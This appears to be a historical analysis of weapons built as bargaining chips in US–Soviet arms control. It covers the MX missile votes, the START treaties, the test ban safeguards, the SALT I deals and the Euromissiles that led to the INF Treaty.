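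The commission therefore defended the missile as a bargaining chip, a sign of resolve and a form of insurance, all at once. In its passage on leverage, it named no concession for which Washington should give the missile up. Miller, in *Leaning on Scowcroft*, called the report "a shrewdly crafted political package". Members who wanted the MX got it, and those who wanted smaller missiles or arms control could also vote for the package.

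### What the votes bought

The administration first used the MX as a bargaining chip with Congress. House Democrats Les Aspin, Norman Dicks and Albert Gore led a group of moderates who wanted Reagan to commit in writing to pursuing arms control seriously. In his *Letter to the Members of the House of Representatives* of 11 May, Reagan (1983) promised to revise his proposal for the START talks in line with the commission's report. He also asked Congress to approve the missile promptly "to signal U.S. resolve".

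On 24 May The Washington Post published Reagan's article "The MX: A Key to Arms Reduction", which Woolf and Cooper cite as an example of the leverage argument. Later that month the House and Senate released $825 million for engineering and flight tests. In the House, 91 Democrats joined 148 Republicans to approve the money.

Aspin, who had once opposed the missile, said that if Congress gave Reagan the MX, it could hold him accountable for getting an agreement. Senator Edward Kennedy said that any Democrat who thought a vote for the MX could "purchase peace" should be ashamed. Eighteen Republican senators who had voted for the flight tests wrote to Reagan that their votes did not mean they agreed on the need to deploy 100 missiles.

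The tallies below come from Voteview, The Christian Science Monitor's *House vote shows MX support slipping* (1983) and the Los Angeles Times. Each tally lists votes for the missile first, however the motion was worded.

| Date | Chamber | What was at stake | For–against the MX |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 December 1982 | House | $988 million for the missile | 176–245 |
| May 1983 | House | Flight-test money | 239–186 |
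| 20 July 1983 | House | Production of the first 27 missiles | 220–207 |
| 1 November 1983 | House | $2.2 billion for production | 217–208 |
| 19 and 20 March 1985 | Senate | $1.5 billion for 21 more missiles | 55–45 both times |
| March 1985 | House | The same 21 missiles, first vote | 219–213 |
| March 1985 | House | The same 21 missiles, final vote | 217–210 |

The House cut the first order from 27 missiles to 21 within a day of approving it in July 1983. Reagan had told members that week, in a letter published by the Reagan Library (1983), that the missile gave his negotiators "vital negotiating leverage" and that "that lever is working". He quoted the Soviet dissident Andrei Sakharov, who had written that talks would be easier if the United States had the MX, "albeit only potentially". Sakharov's qualification arguably supported keeping the option to build the missile more than building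 100 of them.

By March 1985 the administration was bringing a negotiator home from Geneva to lobby for the MX. Jim Wright, the House majority leader, had supported the missile in 1983. According to the Los Angeles Times' *House Votes MX Funding, 219-213*, he now said he would gladly spend ten times as much if he were convinced that 21 missiles would decide the talks. Members could not test before voting whether the missiles would have that effect. Those who doubted it still risked blame if the House rejected the missile and the talks then failed.

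Opponents said support for the missile had peaked with the 1985 vote, and they were right. By December 1986 Congress had cut the planned 100 missiles to 50 (Los Angeles Times, 1986), and the Air Force was about to activate the first ten in Wyoming. The leverage argument had helped win approval for half the planned missiles, but most objections to their vulnerable silos remained.

### Was the missile ever for sale?

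In June 1983 the administration came closest to saying what it would accept in exchange for the MX. Senator Claiborne Pell had asked when the United States would abandon the missile. Kenneth Adelman, director of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, answered that the MX would go ahead unless Moscow reversed its build-up and gave up its medium and heavy ICBMs. Senator Charles Percy welcomed this as the first public sign that the administration would accept "a fair trade", according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Letter states US terms for scrapping MX missile*.

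Moscow had 818 of these missiles, and the United States had already proposed in Geneva that it cut them to 210. Officials said Adelman had not meant that Moscow must give up all of them, but they confirmed that it would have to go below 210 to stop the MX. The Soviet Union would have had to give up most of its best land-based missiles in return for 100 that the United States had not yet built.

Press clippings in the Reagan Library's *MX Missiles* (1983) record reactions to the offer in Washington. Senator Sam Nunn said the offer proved that the MX was a bargaining chip and that "the only question is the price". A senior official said a deal on those terms was "just not in the cards", and a White House official said Moscow was unlikely to make any proposal that would cause the United States to give up the missile. Nunn was right that the administration had named its terms, but its own officials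 did not expect Moscow to accept them.

Reagan suggested a more modest trade in July 1983, when he told Congress that deep reductions could lower the number of missiles deployed. But in March 1985, while asking for 21 more as leverage, he told Congress in a formal report that continued deployment was essential to national security and that all 100 should enter service as soon as possible (White House, *The President's Report on Continuing the Acquisition of the Peacekeeper (MX) Missile*, 1985). At the end of 1986 he still wanted the second 50, although Congress had refused them.

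In May 1983 The Press' *Moscow plans matcher for MX* quoted a Soviet warning that Moscow would answer the MX with a weapon of its own. The threat was credible, because the Scowcroft Commission had noted that the Soviet Union was already testing two new ICBMs.

Woolf finds no evidence that the Reagan administration planned to cancel the MX, and adds that START I did not restrain the missile. Cooper, however, sees an implicit offer in the way the United States developed large and mobile missiles while proposing limits on both. He argues that START's limits on heavy and mobile ICBMs then allowed Washington to curtail MX production, drop the plan to carry the missile on trains and cancel Midgetman.

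Cooper's account of production does not fit the dates. Congress had halved the programme by December 1986, and the two governments did not sign START until July 1991. The plan to put missiles on trains also came too late to have been part of the original offer, because the missile was planned for silos when Congress first voted on production. Reagan chose trains in December 1986, when he also continued the Midgetman programme (Los Angeles Times' *President Backs MX Deployment on Roving Trains*).

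Cooper has a better case on the other two programmes. President George H. W. Bush cancelled the trains in September 1991, two months after signing START, and Midgetman the following January. The treaty may have made it easier for him to give them up, but it did not require him to. START allowed each side 1,100 warheads on mobile ICBMs, and all 50 MX missiles on trains would have carried only 500.

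The limit on heavy missiles did not cover the MX either. Cooper calls the MX a heavy ICBM, but the Scowcroft Commission pointed out that SALT II classed it as a light one, about the size of the Soviet SS-19. START cut the much larger SS-18. Bush also made his decisions as the Soviet Union was falling apart, which was reason enough to drop two expensive missile programmes.

### START I and the claim that the build-up hastened it

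START I limited each side to 6,000 warheads, of which no more than 4,900 could be on ballistic missiles. Some bomber weapons did not count, so the real totals could be higher. Each side could have up to 1,540 warheads on heavy ICBMs, so the Soviet Union had to cut the warheads on its SS-18s by half. This cut was a large part of what the United States had wanted, and the 50 American MX missiles stayed in their silos.

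If the MX helped win that concession, it did so by putting pressure on the Soviet Union, not because the United States gave it up. Woolf cites an analyst who claimed that deploying the MX and new submarine missiles had "hastened" the treaty. She objects that START took nine years, far longer than SALT I or the INF Treaty. The talks made no progress while the defence budget grew by 34 per cent between 1981 and 1986. In the last few years they slowed down partly because the negotiators had to agree on how to limit and count the new American weapons. Disagreement over defences in space also slowed them.

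The budget is an imperfect guide, since weapons enter service years after Congress pays for them. But the talks began to move in 1986, before the first MX was in its silo, so only the prospect of the missile could have helped then. Cooper has some testimony that the prospect mattered. The chief American negotiator told him that his Soviet counterpart had privately admitted that the cost of keeping up added to the pressure on Moscow. This supports the view that the build-up as a whole gave the United States leverage, but does not show that the MX was a necessary part of it. Woolf gives at least as much weight to political change in Moscow after 1985.

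### START II and the trade that did not last

The United States finally offered to give up the MX in START II, which Bush and the Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, signed on 3 January 1993 after less than a year of talks. The treaty would have limited each side to between 3,000 and 3,500 warheads and banned land-based missiles that carried more than one warhead. The United States would have scrapped the MX, and Russia its SS-18s and the newer SS-24s. Eliminating the SS-18 had been the main US goal in arms control for 20 years.

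By then the United States had little to lose by giving up the MX. Woolf notes that the Pentagon had lost interest in the missile because it had found no acceptable mobile base and worried less about a Soviet first strike. Many Americans also hoped to spend less on defence. Yeltsin could not afford to maintain even the forces that START I allowed. Nobody who voted for the missile in 1983 could have foreseen these conditions, so the deal is poor evidence for what Reagan told Congress then.

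START II was also lopsided. It banned multiple warheads on land-based missiles, where Russia had most of its strength, but allowed each side 1,750 warheads on submarines, where the United States was stronger. Russian officials immediately doubted that they could afford to maintain forces as large as the new limits allowed. NATO's expansion, its 1999 intervention in Kosovo and American work on missile defence added to their resentment. When the United States withdrew from the ABM Treaty in 2002, Russia withdrew from START II, which had never taken effect.

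The United States retired the last MX in 2005, but Russia did not give up its SS-18s in return. Russia developed a new ten-warhead missile, the Sarmat, to replace them.

Woolf concludes that a state that accepts terms because it is weak may abandon them when it gets the chance. But weakness alone doesn't explain START II's failure. The Soviet Union signed START I five months before collapsing, and Russia observed that treaty until it expired in 2009. START I set equal ceilings and left each side considerable freedom to choose its mix of forces, whereas START II would have forced Russia to rebuild its forces around weapons it could not afford. In a passage reprinted by the National Institute for Public Policy (2024), the Scowcroft Commission had expected simple overall limits to last longer than detailed rules about which weapons each side could have. A negotiator in a strong position is tempted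 to demand the detailed rules as well, which gives the weaker side more reason to leave the treaty later.

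## Why weapons funded for trading are hard to give up

Weapons programmes more often gain supporters than lose them as they grow, although the Pentagon had largely lost interest in the MX by the time the United States offered to scrap it in START II. Kissinger said he had backed the sea-launched cruise missile as a bargaining chip for SALT II, and expressed surprise that the Pentagon would "fall in love" with it. Scoville, who recounted this in 1977, thought the missile vastly inferior to ballistic missiles but still found Kissinger's naivety hard to understand.

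### How a programme gains defenders

An armed service may not want a weapon at first. But once the money arrives, the service assigns officers to the project, looks for uses for the weapon and writes those uses into its war plans. Anyone who then proposes to trade the weapon away has to explain what will do its job.

Civilian officials have their own reasons to keep a programme going. James Schlesinger, defense secretary from 1973 to 1975, knew that he might not have long in office. According to the OSD Historical Office, which writes the Pentagon's official history, he therefore used the budget to adapt weapons already in development to his nuclear doctrine, even when he found them too expensive. A new missile or submarine can take a decade to develop, so a secretary who expects a short term has to work with the programmes he inherits.

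Contractors and their workers have more at stake than almost anyone else. Cancelling a weapon saves each taxpayer a little, but a factory may lose its main contract. The workers know which member of Congress to call, and few taxpayers will call to support the cancellation.

Cancelling a weapon looks wasteful once a government has spent money on it. The government should ignore that money and compare only the remaining cost with the weapon's value, but even then, a half-built weapon is harder to stop than one not yet started. Suppose a missile costs $10 billion and is worth $8 billion to its owner. The owner would not build it for its own sake, so at the start almost any concession would be enough to stop it. After the owner has spent $5 billion, another $5 billion buys a missile worth $8 billion, so the rival has to offer a concession worth more than $3 billion. Once the missile is complete,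 the concession has to be worth more than $8 billion, less whatever the owner would save by not running it.

Allies can become attached to a weapon too. In 1972, American officials preparing for SALT II expected Moscow to press for limits on American bombers and missiles assigned to NATO, and on the submarine bases in Scotland and Spain. According to the OSD Historical Office's *SALT II*, Kissinger thought the issue had "critical" political importance for relations with NATO. The United States had not sent these forces to Europe to trade them away, but any weapon that an ally sees as a promise of protection is hard to give up, because withdrawing it can look like breaking that promise, whatever its military value.

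A weapon's defenders sometimes lose. On 30 June 1977 President Carter ended plans to produce the B-1 bomber after some eleven years of work, as the Heritage Foundation's *Congress and the Manned Penetrating Bomber Debate* (1980) recounts. He had called the B-1 wasteful during his election campaign. He gave it up without a Soviet concession and proposed to put air-launched cruise missiles on existing bombers instead. Reagan revived the B-1 in 1981.

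### New weapons as the price of a treaty

According to the bargaining-chip argument, building a weapon helps to secure a treaty. But seeking a treaty can also lead a government to build weapons, because people at home can ask for them in exchange for the support the treaty needs. In the United States, the military chiefs have been well placed to do this, since few senators want to vote for a treaty that the chiefs call dangerous.

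In June 1963 the Joint Chiefs of Staff opposed a ban on all nuclear tests unless it allowed tests too small to detect and provided for on-site verification, according to the Office of the Historian's *Unsigned Memorandum to McNamara, July 16* (1963). The treaty that negotiators agreed in Moscow that July avoided the problem by banning tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but not underground.

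The chiefs still saw military disadvantages. In the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *JCS Statement on the Three-Environment Nuclear Test Ban Treaty, August 12*, they concluded that the treaty would leave the Soviet Union ahead in the most powerful weapons, while Soviet engineers could use underground tests to catch up in the smallest. They would accept these risks if the government adopted four "safeguards":

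- an aggressive and continuing programme of underground tests
- modern weapons laboratories that could attract and keep good scientists
- the ability to resume atmospheric tests promptly
- better means of detecting violations and following Soviet and Chinese nuclear work

Their most serious worry was the political risk that "euphoria in the West" would make the United States and its allies less willing to spend on defence. The safeguards partly eased this worry by committing the government to keep spending on nuclear weapons after it signed a treaty to limit tests.

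Senate leaders Mike Mansfield and Everett Dirksen took the matter to President Kennedy, who accepted the safeguards in a letter of 10 September. The Congressional Research Service's *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty* credits the letter with helping to win over Dirksen and, with him, the Senate. The Senate approved the treaty 80 to 19 on 24 September.

The underground tests proved more useful than many had expected. In 1971 Carl Walske, the defense secretary's assistant for atomic energy, said that without them the Poseidon and Minuteman III missiles, which both carried MIRVs, would have been far less effective against defended targets. He also credited the tests with making an effective missile defence possible. So a programme that helped to win votes for one arms agreement had improved MIRVs and missile defences, the weapons that caused the most trouble in the next talks. An essay in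 The New York Review of Books called the treaty a "bonanza" for the military and its industrial allies.

But the safeguards were not responsible for every test that followed. Without a treaty, both countries would probably have kept testing both underground and in the atmosphere. The National Security Archive calls the treaty a significant success for public health but also finds that it helped nuclear arms development by making underground tests routine.

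The readiness to resume atmospheric tests is harder to defend. It was expensive, and the United States never used it. President Ford scaled it back in January 1976, and Congress barred further spending on it in 1993, thirty years after the chiefs had asked for it. Safeguards also don't guarantee that the Senate will approve a treaty. In 1999 the chiefs supported a comprehensive test ban with a package of six safeguards, but the Senate rejected it.

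A treaty can also speed up weapons work before it takes effect. In July 1974 the superpowers agreed to ban underground tests above 150 kilotons, but only from 31 March 1976. According to Scoville, the United States carried out three tests above that size in the three years before the agreement and 15 during the delay. Supporters of the tests used the treaty to ask Congress for extra money.

### What Laird and the chiefs wanted for SALT I

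On 6 June 1972, less than two weeks after Nixon signed the SALT I agreements, Defense Secretary Melvin Laird told reporters that he could not support the agreements if Congress refused to fund the new Trident missile submarine (until recently called ULMS) and other offensive weapons.

Secretary of State William Rogers discussed this with Nixon later that month in a taped conversation. According to the Office of the Historian's *Conversation Among President Nixon, Secretary of State Rogers, and the President’s Assistant*, Rogers said that Laird would not support ratification "unless he got what he wanted on B–1 and on Trident". Nixon wanted both weapons but disliked linking them to the treaty. He feared a fight with senators who liked the treaty and distrusted the weapons, while Rogers feared that hawks would delay the treaty until they had seen the defence budget. They agreed that Rogers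 should defend the agreements and the weapons separately, each on its own merits.

The Joint Chiefs backed Laird. Arms Control Wonk's *SALT's Rise and Fall* (2012) reports that he and Admiral Thomas Moorer, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, made their support for SALT I depend on money for Trident, a new bomber and cruise missiles. Moorer later confirmed his own condition in *The United States and SALT* (1979), a programme held by the American Archive of Public Broadcasting. He said that SALT I had worried him deeply but that he had supported it because Nixon promised to modernise the strategic forces. By then his list of promised weapons also included the MX. He was speaking during the fight over SALT II, so he may have remembered Nixon promising more than he did.

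On 27 July 1972, the Senate voted 47 to 39 against Senator Lloyd Bentsen's proposal to remove about $500 million for speeding up Trident, according to Voteview's *92nd Congress > Senate > Vote 718*. The money covered only the faster schedule, so removing it would not have ended the programme.

Laird probably got nothing from Nixon that the president did not already want. Before the agreements were ready, Nixon had told Laird and Kissinger, "I don't want to give away that submarine thing." Kissinger replied later in the conversation that any agreement must preserve ULMS (the Office of the Historian's *Conversation Among President Nixon, the President’s Assistant for National Security Affairs (Kissinger)*). Laird's public threat put pressure on Congress instead. Senators who wanted the treaty had to consider that voting against Trident might lead the Pentagon to oppose the treaty.

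The treaty also gave officials a reason to ask for a missile defence site that they privately doubted. Laird and the chiefs had insisted on the right to defend Washington, and Laird had guaranteed in writing that Congress would pay for the site. In June 1972 Kissinger called this a major mistake, and Rogers did not think Congress would approve the money. Nixon said he had never thought they should build the site, but he had told congressional leaders that failing to build it would now send "the wrong signal to the Russians".

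Scoville thought concessions like these could do more harm than the treaties did good. Whether they did so in SALT I depends on how much support Nixon needed to win with them. The Senate's 88–2 vote for the ABM Treaty suggests that he had plenty of votes to spare, but the margin might have been much narrower if Laird and Moorer had testified against the treaty.

The promises also made the next negotiation harder. Laird and the chiefs had demanded cruise missiles, among other weapons, in return for supporting SALT I. When Kissinger tried to trade the missiles in SALT II, he was offering Moscow something that the Pentagon believed it had been promised for that support. This may partly explain the Pentagon's attachment to them, which surprised him.

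### The negotiator's dilemma

If a negotiator admits that a weapon is only for trading, the other side offers less in return, but calling the weapon essential makes it harder to give up.

The earlier bargaining example shows what a country loses by admitting that it would scrap a weapon even without a treaty. Country A paid 1 for the weapon and got 7 from the treaty, leaving it with 6. If B learns that A will scrap the weapon even if the talks fail, the weapon no longer makes failure worse for B. Each side then gets 5 from the treaty, as it would have without the weapon, and A is left with 4 after paying for the weapon.

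Nixon dealt with the problem by speaking differently in public and in private. In the June 1972 conversation he said he had told Republican leaders that the United States "didn't have any cards to play with" in offensive weapons, since it was building few new ones and Congress would not pay for a crash programme. He thought the United States had given up nothing in the ABM Treaty either, because Congress would never have approved another missile defence site without it. "You can't talk this way in testimony," he added. Speaking frankly in private helped him win over senators who thought he had conceded too much. But if he had said the same in a public hearing, Moscow would have learned that it had made concessions in return for limits on weapons the United States was not going to build.

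Schlesinger tried to avoid the choice with a conditional statement. In his budget report for fiscal year 1975, which Hayes quotes, he described several research programmes as "hedges against the unknown outcome of SALT II". He said that the United States was ready to reduce its strategic forces, keep them level or increase them, depending on what the Soviet Union did. A government can say this to both its legislature and its rival without contradicting itself. But Schlesinger did not specify which Soviet programme had to stop for which American one to stop. Without such terms, people who want to keep a weapon can always argue that the rival has not done enough.

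### Was keeping the weapons a failure?

Scoville complained that officials could defend a weapon of doubtful military value as something to offer Moscow, or as something to offer the Joint Chiefs in return for their support. He wrote that apparently no programme, however marginal, could be stopped while talks were under way. By his count, eight years of talks had produced no limits on offensive weapons beyond those already in effect when the talks began.

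Bresler and Gray (1977) also examined this problem in *The bargaining chip and SALT*, an article in Political Science Quarterly. Garthoff cited their work a year later in *Salt I*, where he concluded that pursuing bargaining chips can impede arms control and add to arms competition.

If nearly all weapons were called bargaining chips, as the former negotiator complained in The Christian Science Monitor, the fact that the United States kept nearly all of them doesn't show that the label made them harder to give up. It might have kept them without the label.

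Defenders of the weapons can also reply that the military wanted many of them for its own reasons. In WGBH's *SALT I Negotiations*, a former member of the Joint Chiefs said he had wanted American forces to grow at the Soviet rate so that the Third World would not see the United States as weaker. A government that buys a weapon for a reason like this has not failed at bargaining if it never trades the weapon away.

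Choosing between these readings requires knowing what officials intended when they asked for the money, before the programme had defenders.

| Evidence from the time | Suggests a weapon for trading | Suggests a weapon wanted for itself |
|---|---|---|
| When work began | After the rival refused to limit a similar weapon | Before any talks |
| Private instructions | Name a concession that would end the programme | Tell negotiators to protect the programme |
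| First spending | Research that is useful even if the programme stops | Factories, bases and crews |
| Long-term plans | Assume that a treaty removes the weapon | Rely on the weapon with or without a treaty |

Before Congress voted the extra money for Trident in 1972, the president had said in private that he would not give the weapon up, which suggests that it was not meant for trading. Work on the B-1 began about three years before the SALT talks, so it did not start as a bargaining chip for them either, although Kissinger later thought of using it as one. Anyone who voted for these weapons as leverage had been misled, and keeping them did not mean abandoning a planned trade.

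The sea-launched cruise missile fits Scoville's account better, because some officials had expected to drop it within a year. But others had wanted it for military reasons from the start, so the government had no single intention even in this case.

Congress could ask for some of this evidence before it votes. In a closed hearing, an administration could say which concession would end the programme without revealing to the rival the least it would accept. If it could not name a concession, members would have good reason to judge the weapon on its military merits alone.

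## Deploying against a deadline: the Euromissiles and the INF Treaty

The United States did say publicly what it wanted in return for giving up its Euromissiles. In November 1981, two years before the first new American missiles were due in Europe, Reagan offered to cancel them all if the Soviet Union scrapped its own. Six years later the two governments signed a treaty that went further than his offer. Woolf notes that analysts often cite this case as a near-perfect example of weapons producing an agreement. But the arrival of the missiles initially ended the talks, and the Soviet Union accepted the American terms only under a new leader.

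### The SS-20 and the missing link

In 1976 the Soviet Union began to deploy the SS-20, which could reach Western Europe from Soviet territory but not the American mainland. It replaced two older missiles, the SS-4 and SS-5. *The Treaty on Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces* (Bohlen, Burns and colleagues, 2012) explains that the older missiles were inaccurate, carried one warhead each, rarely moved and took a long time to prepare for launch. NATO could hope to destroy them on the ground. The SS-20 carried three warheads and travelled by road.

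Soviet leaders seem to have given little thought to how Western Europe would react. In a chapter of Gassert, Geiger and Wentker (2021), *The INF Treaty of 1987*, Svetlana Savranskaya and Thomas Blanton cite Vitaly Kataev, an official in the Communist Party's defence industry department, who said that the defence minister and the party secretaries for defence and military industry had made the decision without expert advice. The missile's designers and factories had pushed hard for it.

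The United States had withdrawn its own intermediate-range missiles from Europe by 1963. If Soviet missiles struck Western Europe, NATO could reply with short-range weapons, many of which would explode on German soil, or the United States could fire missiles from its own territory and risk an attack on American cities. Some Europeans doubted that a president would take that risk, and feared that the SS-20 would "decouple" the defence of Europe from that of the United States.

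West German chancellor Helmut Schmidt raised the problem in a speech in London on 28 October 1977, arguing that the Soviet advantage in Europe would matter more as the superpowers settled on equal long-range forces through SALT. In January 1979 he told the American, British and French leaders that there was "a missing link" in NATO's plan to answer an attack with gradually heavier force. *The zero option and NATO's dual-track decision* quotes him telling The Economist that he wanted "a sufficient counterweight". He did not want to match the SS-20 one for one.

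American officials had thought the existing forces adequate. According to Bohlen and colleagues, Washington agreed to new missiles to calm its allies.

### A decision that left zero open

On 12 December 1979 NATO's ministers announced that the United States would deploy 572 missiles (108 Pershing IIs and 464 ground-launched cruise missiles) in Western Europe from 1983. In the same "dual-track" decision, they offered the Soviet Union talks on limiting such weapons, and the deployment date served as the deadline for the talks.

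NATO wanted some of the missiles whatever Moscow did. The gap Schmidt described came from the short range of NATO's weapons and the vulnerability of American cities, and both would have remained even if every SS-20 had disappeared. An alliance working group had reported in September that the need for new missiles "stands on its own, independent from arms control". The ministers were vaguer in public, saying that successful talks might "modify the scale" of what NATO needed, which suggested fewer missiles but did not rule out deploying none.

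By that military reasoning, the missiles were not an honest bargaining chip, because NATO would still have wanted some of them after a Soviet concession. Moscow therefore had less reason to concede, since in 1979 it had no assurance that any concession would keep the missiles out.

Yet NATO governments could hardly tell their voters that the United States would deploy its missiles even if the Soviet Union removed its own. *The zero option and NATO's dual-track decision* calls this a paradox, because the governments had formally decided that they needed the missiles but lacked the political will to rule out an agreement that would leave them with none. They accepted what seemed a small risk that Moscow would one day agree to it.

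### From the zero option to the walkout

The Carter administration held brief exploratory talks in Geneva in October 1980. On 18 November 1981, shortly before formal talks began, Reagan offered to deploy no Pershing IIs or ground-launched cruise missiles if the Soviet Union dismantled all its SS-20s, SS-4s and SS-5s. This offer became known as the zero option.

Some supporters of the zero option expected it to fail. Thomas Graham, an American arms control official quoted by the historian Lawrence Wittner in Boston Review, said the administration made the offer to ensure that the talks failed and the deployments went ahead. Richard Perle, the Pentagon official who devised the zero option, denied this. But he recalled that Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger had resisted the idea because he "was afraid the Soviets would accept it". Margaret Thatcher, the British prime minister, wrote that she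 had gone along with it hoping the Soviets would never accept.

Reagan probably meant the offer sincerely. Beth Fischer and Ronald Granieri, in their chapters of Gassert and colleagues' book, both find that he consistently wanted to abolish nuclear weapons, even while he was building more of them. The administration therefore had at least two reasons for the offer, and Soviet officials had to guess which would prevail if they accepted it.

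Moscow had an obvious reason to refuse, since it would have had to scrap missiles already in service in return for missiles that the United States had not yet deployed. Hayes had predicted that no government would make that kind of trade. In January 1982 the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, instead suggested a ceiling of 300 intermediate-range missiles and nuclear-capable aircraft in Europe for each side. Moscow also wanted British and French nuclear weapons to count toward the Western total, but NATO refused.

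The negotiators came closest to a compromise in July 1982, when Paul Nitze, the chief American negotiator, and his Soviet counterpart, Yuli Kvitsinsky, worked out a package during the "walk in the woods". Under the terms Kieninger gives, each side could have had 75 missile launchers in Europe. An American launcher held four single-warhead cruise missiles, so the United States would have had 300 warheads to the Soviet Union's 225. The United States would have deployed no Pershing IIs, and the Soviet Union could have kept 90 SS-20s in Asia.

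Moscow rejected the package in September. Washington had not accepted it either, because Reagan would not give up the Pershing II, which could reach its target in minutes, if the Soviet Union kept equally fast missiles.

The United States then became more flexible, largely because of pressure at home and in Europe, where huge crowds were demonstrating against the missiles. In December Secretary of State George Shultz warned Reagan that allied governments could not withstand the protests unless Washington made reasonable proposals. In March 1983 Reagan proposed an interim agreement allowing each side an equal number of warheads worldwide, between 50 and 450, with zero still the final goal. Moscow rejected this proposal too.

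The Soviet government bet, reasonably, that public opposition would stop the deployment. Schmidt's own party had turned against the missiles, and he lost office in October 1982. But his successor, Helmut Kohl, promised Reagan that West Germany would accept them, "even if I have to do it all by myself". The first missiles arrived in November 1983, and the Soviet delegation walked out of the talks.

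The deadline had therefore failed to produce an agreement. It gave Moscow a date by which to decide, but it also gave the protesters four years to try to stop the missiles, and Moscow a reason to wait and see whether they succeeded. Moscow doubted that NATO would go through with the deployment until the missiles arrived.

### What Moscow conceded, and when

The Soviet position changed little as the deadline approached, and most of the important concessions came in 1986 and 1987. The table draws on Kieninger, Woolf, and Savranskaya and Blanton.

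| Date | Soviet leader | Soviet position |
|---|---|---|
| January 1982 | Brezhnev | A ceiling of 300 missiles and aircraft a side in Europe |
| November 1983 | Andropov | Leaves the talks |
| November 1984 to January 1985 | Chernenko | Proposes, then agrees to, new talks on intermediate-range, long-range and space weapons |
| November 1985 | Gorbachev | No cuts in offensive missiles unless Washington gives up space-based defences |
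| January 1986 | Gorbachev | No intermediate-range missiles in Europe, but no limit on those in Asia |
| September and October 1986 | Gorbachev | Stops counting British and French weapons; would keep only 100 warheads, all in Asia |
| February 1987 | Gorbachev | Stops making agreement depend on space-based defences |
| April to July 1987 | Gorbachev | No intermediate-range or shorter-range missiles anywhere |

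The offer of January 1986 was the first stage of a plan to abolish all nuclear weapons by the end of the century. The plan came from the military, not from Gorbachev's reformist advisers. According to Savranskaya and Blanton, Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, chief of the General Staff, had begun work on it with a few military experts by the spring of 1985. He wanted to remove American missiles from Europe while the Soviet Union kept its advantage in tanks and troops. Like some of the Americans behind the zero option, the drafters thought the other side would almost certainly refuse.

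Gorbachev took the plan more seriously than those who proposed it did, and he went further than they wanted. The clearest example is the SS-23, or Oka, a new missile that the Soviet military had tested only to 400 kilometres, short of the treaty's 500-kilometre threshold. In April 1987 Shultz insisted on including it, saying the United States would otherwise have to deploy similar missiles in Europe, and Gorbachev agreed.

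Gorbachev had kept Akhromeyev out of that part of the meeting. The defence minister, Sergei Sokolov, called the decision a "state crime". In May a young West German flew a small plane across hundreds of miles of Soviet airspace and landed near Red Square, and Gorbachev used the embarrassment to replace Sokolov. But Shultz's demand was more reasonable than the generals claimed. A Soviet paper from that October put the real range of a modified Oka at up to 600 kilometres, and its drafters advised against telling the Americans.

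Gorbachev also accepted inspections, which earlier Soviet governments had resisted. In March 1987 Moscow proposed inspections at any time and place, but Washington was unwilling to accept this on its own territory. The two sides settled on inspections of listed sites, some at short notice, and permanent monitoring at one missile assembly plant in each country.

Reagan and Gorbachev signed the treaty on 8 December 1987, and the Senate approved it by 93 votes to 5. Each side had three years from 1 June 1988 to destroy the missiles the treaty banned.

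| Missiles destroyed | Soviet | American |
|---|---|---|
| Intermediate-range | 654 SS-20, 149 SS-4, 80 cruise missiles, 6 SS-5 | 443 cruise missiles, 234 Pershing II |
| Shorter-range | 718 SS-12, 239 SS-23 | 169 Pershing IA |
| Total | 1,846 | 846 |

These figures, from Gassert and colleagues, add up to the usual total of 2,692. Woolf's figure of about 1,750 Soviet missiles is too low, since it would leave the total nearly 100 short.

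The Soviet Union gave up more than two missiles for every American one. But the missiles destroyed were only 3 or 4 per cent of the two nuclear arsenals, and the treaty did not require either side to destroy the warheads. It also did not cover missiles on ships and aircraft. In 1990 the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* reported that Pershing II warheads might soon return to Europe inside new bombs.

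### Did the deployments bring Moscow round?

American officials who worked on the treaty mostly credit the deployments. Cooper interviewed several of them. Elaine Bunn called the deployments "absolutely essential" and said that Moscow had not expected the alliance to carry them out. Ronald Lehman recalled that Soviet negotiators became serious in 1985, even before Gorbachev took power. These officials had reason to think well of their own policy and were recalling events decades later, so the dates of those events are better evidence than their memories.

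The dates support Cooper's account of the return to the talks. Chernenko proposed new negotiations in a letter to Reagan on 17 November 1984, and Gromyko and Shultz agreed on them in January. Woolf points out that Gorbachev had become leader by the time the talks resumed in March 1985. But he took office two months after that agreement, so his arrival cannot explain why Moscow came back, though the walkout's failure to stop the missiles can.

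Cooper overstates how far the deployments had progressed when Moscow returned to the talks in January 1985. He writes that they were nearing completion, but by his own account they took about two years, so they were little more than half done. The Dutch government had also not made its final decision to accept its share, and Moscow still had a chance of limiting the number of missiles deployed.

Moscow had other reasons to return besides the missiles. At the January meeting Gromyko complained that the United States would use the Strategic Defense Initiative for blackmail. Chernenko's letter had asked for talks on space weapons as well as missiles. He sent it shortly after Reagan's re-election, when Moscow could no longer hope for a different president. The deployments probably helped to bring the Soviet Union back, but the evidence does not isolate their effect.

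The Soviet Union did not accept the American terms when it returned to the talks. Negotiators made little progress in 1985, although the American missiles were in Europe and more were arriving. Woolf reasonably concludes that deployment was not enough on its own to bring about an agreement, because the same missiles had led an earlier Soviet leadership to walk out.

### Gorbachev and the Pershing II

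Gorbachev wanted to reduce the burden of the arms race on the Soviet economy and to improve relations with the West while he reformed the country. Woolf thinks these aims mattered at least as much as the American missiles. *Ronald Reagan and the Cold War* quotes Gorbachev's adviser Anatoly Chernyaev, who thought the increase in American military power had "perhaps" played no role in Soviet decisions. Anatoly Dobrynin, the former Soviet ambassador, likewise blamed the country's troubles on its own economic system.

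They were speaking of the American build-up in general, and their account doesn't fit what Gorbachev said about the Pershing II. In October 1986, preparing for his summit with Reagan at Reykjavik, he called the missile "a gun pressed to our temple", and he used a similar image in his memoirs. Soviet officials claimed that it could hit its targets five to eight minutes after launch, while NATO's experts calculated 15 to 20 minutes. West German diplomats eventually realised that the figures differed because Soviet sensors needed about ten minutes to confirm a launch, and the Soviet figure was roughly the warning time that remained.

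American specialists doubted that the Pershing II had the range and accuracy to destroy the Soviet leadership in a surprise attack. Soviet leaders never believed them, and the Soviet view was the one that mattered in the bargaining. Savranskaya and Blanton report that Soviet military leaders supported the treaty because it removed these missiles, although many objected to giving up the Oka. Without the Pershing II, Akhromeyev would have had much less reason to support a ban, and Gorbachev would have had less to show his generals in return for the SS-20s.

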